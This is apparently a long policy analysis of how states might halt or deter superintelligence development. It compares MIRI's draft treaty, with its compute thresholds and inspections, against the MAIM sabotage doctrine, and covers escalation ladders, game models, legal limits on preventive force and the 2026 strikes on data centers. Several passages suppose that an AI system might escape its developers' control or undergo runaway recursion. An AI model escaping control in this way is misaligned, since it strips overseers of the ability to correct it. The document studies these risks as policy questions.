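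They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and hardware by comparison with Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
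| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The limits on training and on hardware support each other. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored laboratory would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and longer in practice because real systems run well below full speed. The limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, is easier to evade. The same laboratory could exceed it in about ten weeks at full speed, so someone with a copy of an existing advanced model might secretly improve it beyond what the draft allows.

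The ceiling is deliberately lower than the amount of computation companies were already using to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would permit, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using these models, but developers would need a special exemption to train successors on the same scale. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

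MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it chose cautious thresholds because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. Those thresholds might still be too high. A commenter under the post thought 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day, might be enough for superintelligence. The commenter concluded that nobody could enforce a limit that low, and that a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

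Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, governments would have to shrink the largest cluster they leave unmonitored at the same rate. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and eventually ordinary computers would become dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

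An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Force in the draft, and who may use it

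Article XII of MIRI's agreement allows a state to take "Protective Actions" against any country, signatory or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not annex territory or change a regime. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, and say they made the power explicit because deterrence is central to making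 the agreement work.

The disagreement with MAIM is therefore about when force becomes legitimate. Under MAIM, a government attacks when it judges that a rival's project threatens its survival. Under MIRI's draft, it needs evidence that the rival broke rules both sides had accepted. Any unauthorized training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developers intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also want declared limits, but in their scheme one state declares a limit and the other may reject it, whereas under MIRI's draft both have agreed to the limits.

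The draft changes less about who decides whether to act. Scher and colleagues let a single state launch a Protective Action, which the Executive Council reviews only afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also veto a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. If China suspected a secret American project and the United States vetoed the inspection, Chinese leaders would have to rely on their own spies to decide whether to attack. Their position would be similar under MAIM, but the draft would give them a more precise standard and inspectors inside every declared facility.

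Scher and colleagues seem to accept this. They write that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they set short deadlines (36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain) in the hope that governments will wait for an answer. A state that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack if it later pursues superintelligence. They admit that this is hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

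MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published the same month, describes the purpose of force differently. It argues that some powerful actors would want superintelligence too badly to be deterred, so the agreement should work like a wartime alliance that defeats a threat. This is a weaker basis for restraint than the draft's careful conditions, because an alliance trying to make superintelligence impossible has more reason to strike early than one relying on deterrence.

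### The price of early limits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their plan. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades. The United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the powers they gained over chips and researchers.

The authors reply that people could go on using existing AI, and that the technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the limits. They think the present course is more likely to lead to dictatorship, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their main argument is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the limits. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or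 more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. If Mazarr's forecast is right, a decades-long halt would sacrifice a great deal to avoid dangers that societies could manage one at a time.

The more immediate problem is getting the United States and China to agree. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither country was worried enough to stop, and when Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the agreement again under the same title in July 2026, they still said that the political will did not exist. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

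MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could make the agreement work without every country's signature. That deals with smaller countries that refuse, but the coalition still needs the United States and China. As evidence that those two could cooperate, MIRI cites enemies who joined forces against a greater danger, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, or China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. In most of its examples, an enemy army was already advancing. Superintelligence might give no comparable warning, and MIRI says only that it hopes the threat becomes clear in time.

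MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. In the staged path it described in May 2026, the United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would also track its own chips and share some information. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them together.

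The early stages resemble what Mazarr and Mueller recommend, and governments could carry them out without threatening anyone's data centers. The proposals differ on what would persuade governments to accept limits once those limits require sacrifices. MIRI expects a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger to persuade them, while MAIM's defenders expect the fear of sabotage to do so.

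## Whether a stand-off would last long enough to negotiate

Arms agreements between hostile powers take years. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969 and signed the first agreements in May 1972, even though each side could already photograph the other's missile launchers from space. Governments negotiating over AI would also have to develop much of the inspection technology as they went. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for several years while this happens. During that time, the threat of sabotage would have to keep either side from reaching superintelligence, and do so without starting a war.

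### Comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney gave a reason for each of their verdicts on the seven conditions behind MAD.

| Condition | Under MAD | Under MAIM | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable red line | Everyone recognizes a nuclear launch | AI improves in small steps, with no obvious point at which to respond | Missing |
| Visible threat | A state sees the missiles in time to react | A rival may hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge one they can see | Missing |
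| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to hit | Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods or act with no clear operator | Missing |
| Surviving weapons | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether a state could still respond after an AI-enabled attack | Doubtful |
| Weapons that work | Retaliation would almost certainly get through | Sabotage might fail, or developers might rebuild elsewhere | Doubtful |
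| Weapons under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape its developers | Doubtful |
| Shared understanding | Each side knows all of the above | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that prevention requires neither retaliation nor attribution, and that MAD itself has worked even though real conditions have departed from its assumptions in several ways.

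The reply removes the need for surviving weapons and changes what the condition about control means. Nuclear powers tolerate each other's warheads partly because the warheads stay under their owners' control. An AI project that might escape its developers' control frightens everyone, which gives rivals more reason to sabotage it and its own government more reason to accept limits. But the same risk makes waiting more dangerous, because a government that attacks too late may face a disaster it cannot undo.

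The problem of attribution is harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government may hesitate to start a project it expects someone to sabotage, even if it doesn't know who. But they also want to use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that can't identify the saboteur doesn't know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. It might take the damage for an accident or blame the wrong country. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project, but a saboteur that wants to bargain will eventually have to admit what it did, which invites retaliation.

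MAIM still needs projects that rivals can see, limits they can recognize, sabotage that works and governments that understand the arrangement. Governments may come to understand it with time, and Wildeford and Delaney say only that they don't yet. Whether sabotage works well enough is a harder problem.

### The cost of waiting

Mazarr objects to a standing policy of striking first, and his objection would hold even if sabotage worked perfectly. He writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". The American and Soviet governments explored weapons and doctrines for striking first, but he argues that their senior leaders always recognized that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

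An American president who feared a Soviet attack in 1970 could wait for better information, because US missile submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate. A government watching a rival's AI project cannot be sure that its threat of sabotage will still work if it waits. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

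A government may feel pressure to attack early if it expects its rival's defenses to improve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it counts domination by the rival as a loss of 100 and the consequences of attacking as a loss of 20, and thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing domination. Attacking looks worthwhile if the chance of domination exceeds 40 percent, since 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. If the government expects an attack a year later to have only a 25 percent chance of working, the threshold will then be 80 percent. A government that put the chance of domination at 50 percent in both years would have to attack this year or give up the option, because an attack would no longer look worthwhile next year.

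The defenders answer this in part by advising against hardening. If both sides stay exposed, an attack next year is as likely to work as an attack today, so neither has to hurry for fear that sabotage will get harder. They would still face the deadline set by the AI project itself.

Mazarr and his two RAND colleagues warned of a hair-trigger balance because that deadline would be hard to recognize. Nobody would know exactly when a rival's project had become dangerous, so each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja offer the escalation ladder as a way to reduce this danger, and it does help. A government that suspects a dangerous project can begin with covert sabotage, and if it turns out to be wrong, the rival has lost some computing time and probably nobody has died. The hair-trigger warning applies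 more to a missile strike on a data center than to these early steps.

The ladder takes time to climb, however. If its five steps were spread over six months, a government would have about five weeks at each to act, assess the damage and give the rival a chance to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would probably be long enough. They report that David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days to weeks, in which case a government would have to skip most of the ladder or attack much earlier.

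A slow approach to AGI might not be calm either. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the Perry World House volume, argues that the dangers come largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when the state of the technology is ambiguous and governments are more likely to miscalculate. Kreps thinks accelerating development could improve stability, though that would leave negotiators very little time. Her argument is still a problem for MAIM, because successful sabotage would give diplomats more time by lengthening the period she considers dangerous.

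The beliefs leaders need to take MAIM seriously are much the same as those that make a preventive attack likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND researchers concluded in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that such an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. A lasting stand-off therefore requires governments to stay worried enough to threaten sabotage but uncertain enough to keep waiting, for years, while AI improves.

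### Slowing a project without stopping it

The stand-off could also fail because the threat of sabotage is too weak to make anyone stop. Rehman and colleagues argued that halting would leave a state about as badly off as being sabotaged. If so, the state might as well carry on, since it wins if it escapes sabotage.

That argument assumes that obeying the threat means giving up the whole program. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion. A state that avoided recursion could keep the rest of its AI industry, whereas a serious attack on its data centers would damage that industry as well as the forbidden project. The state would then lose much less by obeying than by defying the threat. The threat is most effective when it requires little, provided the target knows what is required.

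MIRI doubts that sabotage would do so much damage. Developers watch large training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference eventually and could go back to a version saved before it. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many machines of different designs, run by different organizations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones, and a government would be more hesitant to use them. MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a rival's project but could not prevent the rival from getting superintelligence.

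Stuxnet is only one case, and its makers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns, so they had reason to keep it small. An openly hostile attack would not have that limit. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the early steps of the escalation ladder than the later ones, though governments are also most willing to take the early steps.

MIRI's larger point is that losing a few months will not deter leaders who believe that the winner will dominate permanently and the loser will be subjugated. To deter them, the saboteur would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is more likely to end in war. MIRI allows that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the expected gains outweighed the losses. But fear could also make them accept risks they would normally refuse. Governments may also hesitate to restrain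 private companies they are counting on to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, even if nobody attacked them, and would have less left for research. If it also refused inspections and negotiations through several rounds of escalation, its rivals would know that it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what these are, but the steps left on their escalation ladder by then are physical strikes and wider hostilities.

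Sabotage may give negotiators enough time just by delaying AI development. If the leading project is two years from superintelligence and sabotage halves its speed, diplomats would have four years, which is longer than the first SALT agreements took. Later attacks would probably gain less time, though, because defenses keep working once a state has paid for them. The first attack might gain a year and the third only a few months.

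The years of negotiation need not be entirely peaceful. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbor of Haiphong, which Soviet ships used to supply North Vietnam, and less than three weeks later the American and Soviet governments signed the first SALT agreements. But those mines lay off the coast of a Soviet ally, and repeated sabotage of a rival's most valuable industry on its own soil would strain negotiations much more.

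### What happens in games and models

There are no real cases of two powers sabotaging each other's superintelligence projects, so part of the evidence comes from exercises in which people play the governments. A MIRI essay reports that in two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The result was stable in the sense that both sides kept going, only more slowly. The essay adds that in no scenario observed by the time of writing had espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that this was a limited sample.

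Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams represent governments such as China and the United States. The game's developers found that teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes went further than covert sabotage and took military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers had grown more concerned about this over time. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

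Games like these are weak evidence about how well sabotage works, because the rules or the referee usually determine how much damage an attack does. If the designers assume that developers can always recover, no attack in the game can end a project. The games are somewhat better evidence about what people choose to do when they think they are losing a race, though the players aren't risking a real war.

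*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Their economies grow most if both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is the most discouraging for a treaty. In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation because each can punish the other for cheating, and MAIM's defenders are hoping for something like that.

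The model supports their forecast that states will turn to sabotage. It also suggests that a sabotage contest could last, since in an equilibrium neither side gains by stopping alone. But the two sides would keep attacking each other, leaving both economies smaller than they could be. That would give both governments a reason to negotiate, though neither could safely stop without proof that the other had stopped too.

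If sabotage were already the better choice for each side, there would probably be more of it. MIRI raised this issue in April 2025, when it could point to no such efforts against AI progress beyond export controls. Leaders may not have believed that the stakes were so high, or governments may have kept their sabotage secret. If the first explanation is right, no stand-off had begun, so how long one would last was still untested.

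### A numerical estimate

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) estimates how likely the stand-off is to slow anyone down. Its example, in which the United States is in the lead and China does the sabotage, depends on three claims.

1. China expects that it would lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Delaney puts this at 70 percent, expecting Chinese awareness of AI to grow but doubting that officials will readily accept futuristic ideas about total dominance.
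2. If so, China sabotages American AI work and costs it half a year or more. Delaney gives this 60 percent. The strategic case is strong, but leaders and institutions would find such an attack hard to begin. One obstacle is that American commanders could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead.
3. If both of those things happen, the United States gives way. Delaney gives this 60 percent as well, on the grounds that Americans would badly want to avoid a major war.

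Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. Delaney treats the claims as mostly independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they aren't, because each probability already assumes that the earlier claims are true.

The same figures also show how the other 75 percent divides up. The last column shows the results if each of the three figures is 80 percent.

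| Outcome | Delaney's figures | Each figure at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose almost all its power | 30% | 20% |
| China expects it, but no sabotage costs the United States six months | 28% | 16% |
| Sabotage costs six months, and the United States does not give way | 17% | 13% |
| Sabotage costs six months, and the United States gives way | 25% | 51% |

Modest changes in the three figures can therefore double the result. Someone who finds each claim slightly more plausible than Delaney does would expect the stand-off to work more often than not.

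The third outcome is the most dangerous for negotiators, and on Delaney's figures it is two-thirds as likely as success. It need not mean war, since the United States might rebuild in better-protected sites. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier described a policy of promising massive retaliation, hardening US projects and concealing their progress, which would make defiance more likely. They also noted that domestic opponents could portray a president who negotiated under threat as giving in to blackmail. But Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to commit sabotage, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones. That bargain would be easier to defend at home than surrender.

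The figures also depend on one another. Delaney acknowledges that Chinese leaders would be less willing to attack if they expected a fierce American response. If American resolve lowered both 60 percent figures to 40 percent, the result would fall from 25 percent to 11 percent. If Chinese leaders' confidence that the United States would compromise raised both figures to 80 percent, the result would rise to 45 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on what each government believes about the other's resolve.

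The estimate also fits the treaty argument poorly, because the second claim requires sabotage that actually causes a six-month delay. MAIM's defenders most want both governments to hold back from attacking, and that outcome wouldn't satisfy the claim, although Delaney's conclusion covers threats as well as attacks. The 25 percent may therefore be too low as a forecast that MAIM will slow AI, but much of it covers cases in which China has already attacked American companies. The estimate also includes only Chinese sabotage of American companies, although the United States could sabotage Chinese projects, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

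The largest omission is time. A six-month delay is a fifth of the time the first SALT agreements took to negotiate. Delaney means six months as a minimum and thinks the delay could be much longer, but treats whether the stand-off would survive for years as a separate question. If the stand-off, once formed, has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That lowers Delaney's 25 percent to 15 and the more optimistic 51 percent to 30. With a 20 percent chance of collapse each year, they fall to 8 and 17 percent. These annual rates are only illustrations, but they show that a stand-off can be unlikely to collapse in any one year and still be unlikely to last until a treaty is ready.

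Delaney thinks that how long a stand-off lasts depends mainly on verification, because a government that can't check on its rival will be tempted to break out first. If so, the risk of collapse would be highest in the early years, before inspections began, and could fall as each side learned more about the other's projects.

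## Whether the threat makes preventive attack acceptable

One objection is that even if the stand-off held for years and nobody carried out the threat, it could still do damage by getting governments used to the idea that attacking one another's AI companies is acceptable.

1. A published doctrine of sabotage treats civilian AI work as a legitimate target. The companies that train the most advanced models also run chatbots, office software and cloud services, and most of their employees are civilians.
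2. Each state judges for itself when to strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, tell states to expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The most anxious government would therefore set the threshold for everyone.
3. A treaty built on the doctrine would inherit that right. The parties would agree on limits, but each could still claim that a project within the limits threatened its survival, and attack it.

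Rehman and colleagues made the basic charge in their March 2025 RAND commentary, where they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote the phrase in their reply. Wildeford and Delaney add that people now see training an AI model as a normal, legitimate activity and missile strikes on data centers as "beyond the pale". For MAIM to hold, governments would have to treat large training runs or data centers as acts of war.

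Wildeford and Delaney offered this as a reason to doubt that the stand-off would form, but it is also a reason to worry if it does. Governments that had spent years arguing that data centers were fair targets could not easily restore the old taboo once a treaty made sabotage unnecessary.

### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the RAND commentary mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a state that threatens to sabotage the attempt is trying to keep some balance of power. They call sabotage a proportionate response because a successful attempt could disable the nuclear deterrent that protects the other side from annihilation. The risk of losing control of a recursion would alarm even the developer's allies.

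Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once security officials grasp the danger, governments will become more tolerant of sabotage and will have little trouble justifying it at home or abroad.

Proportionality restrains states less in this argument than it seems to. It limits a response according to the danger, and if the danger is permanent subjugation or human extinction, almost any attack looks proportionate. The escalation ladder restrains states more, because states following it try mild measures first.

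The comparison with 1930 also has a weakness. In accepting MAD, people accepted that rivals would own nuclear weapons and retaliate with them, but striking first remained taboo. MAIM requires people to accept attacking first. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of fear leading people to consider this. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States held back in both cases. China tested a bomb in 1964 and later built a working relationship with the United States.

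Attacks on smaller countries' nuclear programs are better evidence that norms can shift. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but adopted no such resolution when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. This is partly because the United States could veto any resolution against itself. Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would react to an attack at home.

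Any country could also invoke the new norm. An American government that adopted the doctrine would have to accept that Chinese leaders could cite it to justify sabotaging OpenAI, and that Russian leaders could cite it to justify sabotaging AI projects in both countries. The defenders accept this because they want the vulnerability to be mutual. It is much less clear whether American voters and companies would accept it.

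### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territory or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that defends itself must report this to the Council immediately. The Council can also authorize force.

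These rules do not support the defenders' claim that a bid for dominance is itself the aggression. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted a limit. The same reasoning would apply to AI. Building superintelligence may be reckless and frightening, but it breaks no rule on the use of force until states agree to restrict it.

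The UN Charter's ban on threats of force matters as much as its ban on the use of force. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a stated readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful. Nuclear deterrence fits this rule fairly comfortably because it threatens retaliation, but MAIM does not, because it threatens preventive attack. If the doctrine includes missile strikes, publishing it could by itself violate the Charter.

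The defenders' best legal argument is that a state may use force before it is attacked. Lawyers disagree about this, but many governments, including those of the United States and Britain, claim a right to act against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

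Sabotage under MAIM fails this test almost by design, because the escalation ladder offers a choice of means and takes months to climb, which leaves time for deliberation. A government that followed the defenders' advice and escalated patiently would weaken its own claim that the threat was imminent. One that waited until the last moment would have a better legal case but would be more likely to need missiles.

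Some lawyers prefer a looser test, which asks whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took this view. This test suits MAIM better, since an intelligence recursion could end a rival's chance to defend itself within months. But the experts also required that the attacker be clearly committed to launching an armed attack. A government might start a recursion to cure diseases or win markets, or with no settled plan, and its rivals would be reacting to what it might later be able to do.

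In his chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller observes that a pre-emptive war, fought to forestall an imminent attack, may be legal, and that a merely preventive one, fought against a more distant threat, usually is not. The administration of George W. Bush tried to blur this distinction in 2002, when it argued that governments should adapt the idea of imminence to enemies who might acquire terrible weapons and use them without warning. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general considered the argument two years later. It warned that allowing one state to attack preventively on its own "is to allow all," and concluded that states should take evidence of such distant threats to the Security Council.

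The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI raises a different legal issue, because the rival intends no harm. The nearest doctrine is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was spilling its cargo, and no government protested. An escaping AI would differ from this case because the tanker's owners had abandoned it before the bombing, whereas a working data center belongs to a government or company that would object. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, and lawyers dispute whether it can excuse any smaller use of force on another state's territory.

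A defender might say, probably correctly, that no government would let its country fall under foreign domination to comply with the Charter. But a prediction that states will break the law is not a reason for them to announce in advance that breaking it is legitimate.

### Where covert sabotage falls

Most steps on the escalation ladder stop short of missile strikes, and the law on them is less definite. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its effects, so the same intrusion can break different rules depending on whether it slows a computer or destroys it.

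| Step on the ladder | Likely legal status | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general rule of international law forbids it | States seldom offer one |
| Covert sabotage that slows a project without physical damage | Probably unlawful interference, short of force | An earlier legal breach by the target |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably a use of force, perhaps an armed attack | Self-defense or Security Council approval |
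| Missile strike on a data center | A use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack | Self-defense or Security Council approval |

The *Tallinn Manual*'s legal experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but were divided on whether it amounted to an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to respond with force.

Governments also disagree about the second row. Britain doubts that international law contains a separate rule protecting sovereignty in cyberspace, while France says that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without causing physical damage. Even on Britain's view, a state may not coerce another state over matters that the other is free to decide for itself, which normally include research policy. Sabotage intended to force a government to abandon AI research would probably break that rule.

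A state may respond to a legal wrong with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that does not involve force. Countermeasures could cover much of the low end of the escalation ladder, but only if the target had already broken an obligation. As long as no rule limits AI development, neither a company that starts a recursion nor its government has broken one.

According to Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, UN expert groups have also issued nonbinding norms since 2015 against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. The defenders' ladder includes cyberattacks on power plants that feed data centers. Such attacks could easily violate these norms, though an attack confined to a company's experimental training run might not.

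Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyber sabotage partly because some of it leaves few overt signs and can do severe damage "with minimal diplomatic fallout". If they are right, covert sabotage would damage the norm against attack less than missiles would, but it would not create a new norm. International custom changes when states act openly and claim a right to do so, and a government that denies an operation claims no such right. The public change in attitudes that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would therefore have to come from governments that admitted their sabotage.

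### Attacks on data centers in 2026

When Wildeford and Delaney called missile strikes on data centers unthinkable, no state had openly carried one out against a major cloud company. That changed during a war unrelated to superintelligence. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran responded with drones and missiles against several of its neighbors. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported Amazon's account that drones directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain.

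*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. It disabled two of Amazon's three groups of data centers in the Emirates at once, so the usual backups failed, and banks, payment companies and a large ride-hailing service reported outages. The sites were still offline in mid-September, more than six months later, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

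Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the data centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Iranian state media claimed that the American military was using AI hosted on Amazon's servers, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iran's stated reason for the attack was thus the AI's use in a current war, whereas under MAIM a state would attack a project because of what its AI might make possible later.

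The most concrete reaction by any government was to do the same. Hickey and colleagues write that American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of facilities in the region that they called "enemy technology infrastructure", some of them belonging to large American technology companies. One agency, Tasnim, warned that Iran's legitimate targets would expand as the war spread to infrastructure, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

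Legal writers were much more critical than the belligerents. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, and SMEX argued that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* is more conditional. It sets aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against its neighbors and applies the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight once a war has begun. An attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran could therefore target the data centers if they were serving enemy forces, subject to limits on civilian harm, but the strikes were illegal if the data centers were neither serving those forces nor about to.

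Nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows which was true. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and finds that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful. Just Security adds that the attacker must determine what a target is used for before striking, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data center to find out what it was for. Iranian state television gave roughly that reason for the attack.

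The same rules would apply to a missile strike under MAIM, because the strike would itself start an armed conflict, and they would be hard to satisfy. Just Security argues that a data center does not become a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that armed forces now use elsewhere. Attacking it has to offer a real military advantage based on its current or planned military use, and the advantage of preventing a possible future superweapon is speculative. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the site as civilian. MAIM, by contrast, may give a government a strong reason to attack a rival's project when it is unsure whether the project is dangerous.

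The law gives less protection to companies that work closely with armed forces. The Intercept (2026) reported that legal scholars had warned that cloud facilities can become targets when militaries depend on them. American and Israeli legal doctrine treats a building with mixed uses as a single military target. The Red Cross holds that an attacker must still count the harm to the civilian part and use a more precise method, such as a cyber operation, if one is feasible. On that view, the law of war would support the defenders' preference for cyber sabotage over missiles, at least between countries already at war.

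Attacking a data center can also draw its host country into the conflict. Strikes on their territory, some of them against an American company's property, drew the UAE and Bahrain into a war with Iran. OpenAI and its partners are building Stargate UAE, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If China attacked the campus to slow American AI, it would also be attacking the UAE. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centers can widen a conflict in this way.

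These events partly support the prediction that norms adapt. States have now openly bombed data centers, and at least one has published a list of others it considers legitimate targets. But they did so during a war, on the argument that factories and communications serving an enemy army may be attacked. That argument goes back at least to 1898, when the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables off Cuba during the war with Spain. Abuwasel notes that a tribunal refused the company compensation in 1923. The argument does not justify destroying a peaceful competitor's laboratory because its research might succeed.

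### Enforcement by one state and enforcement by agreement

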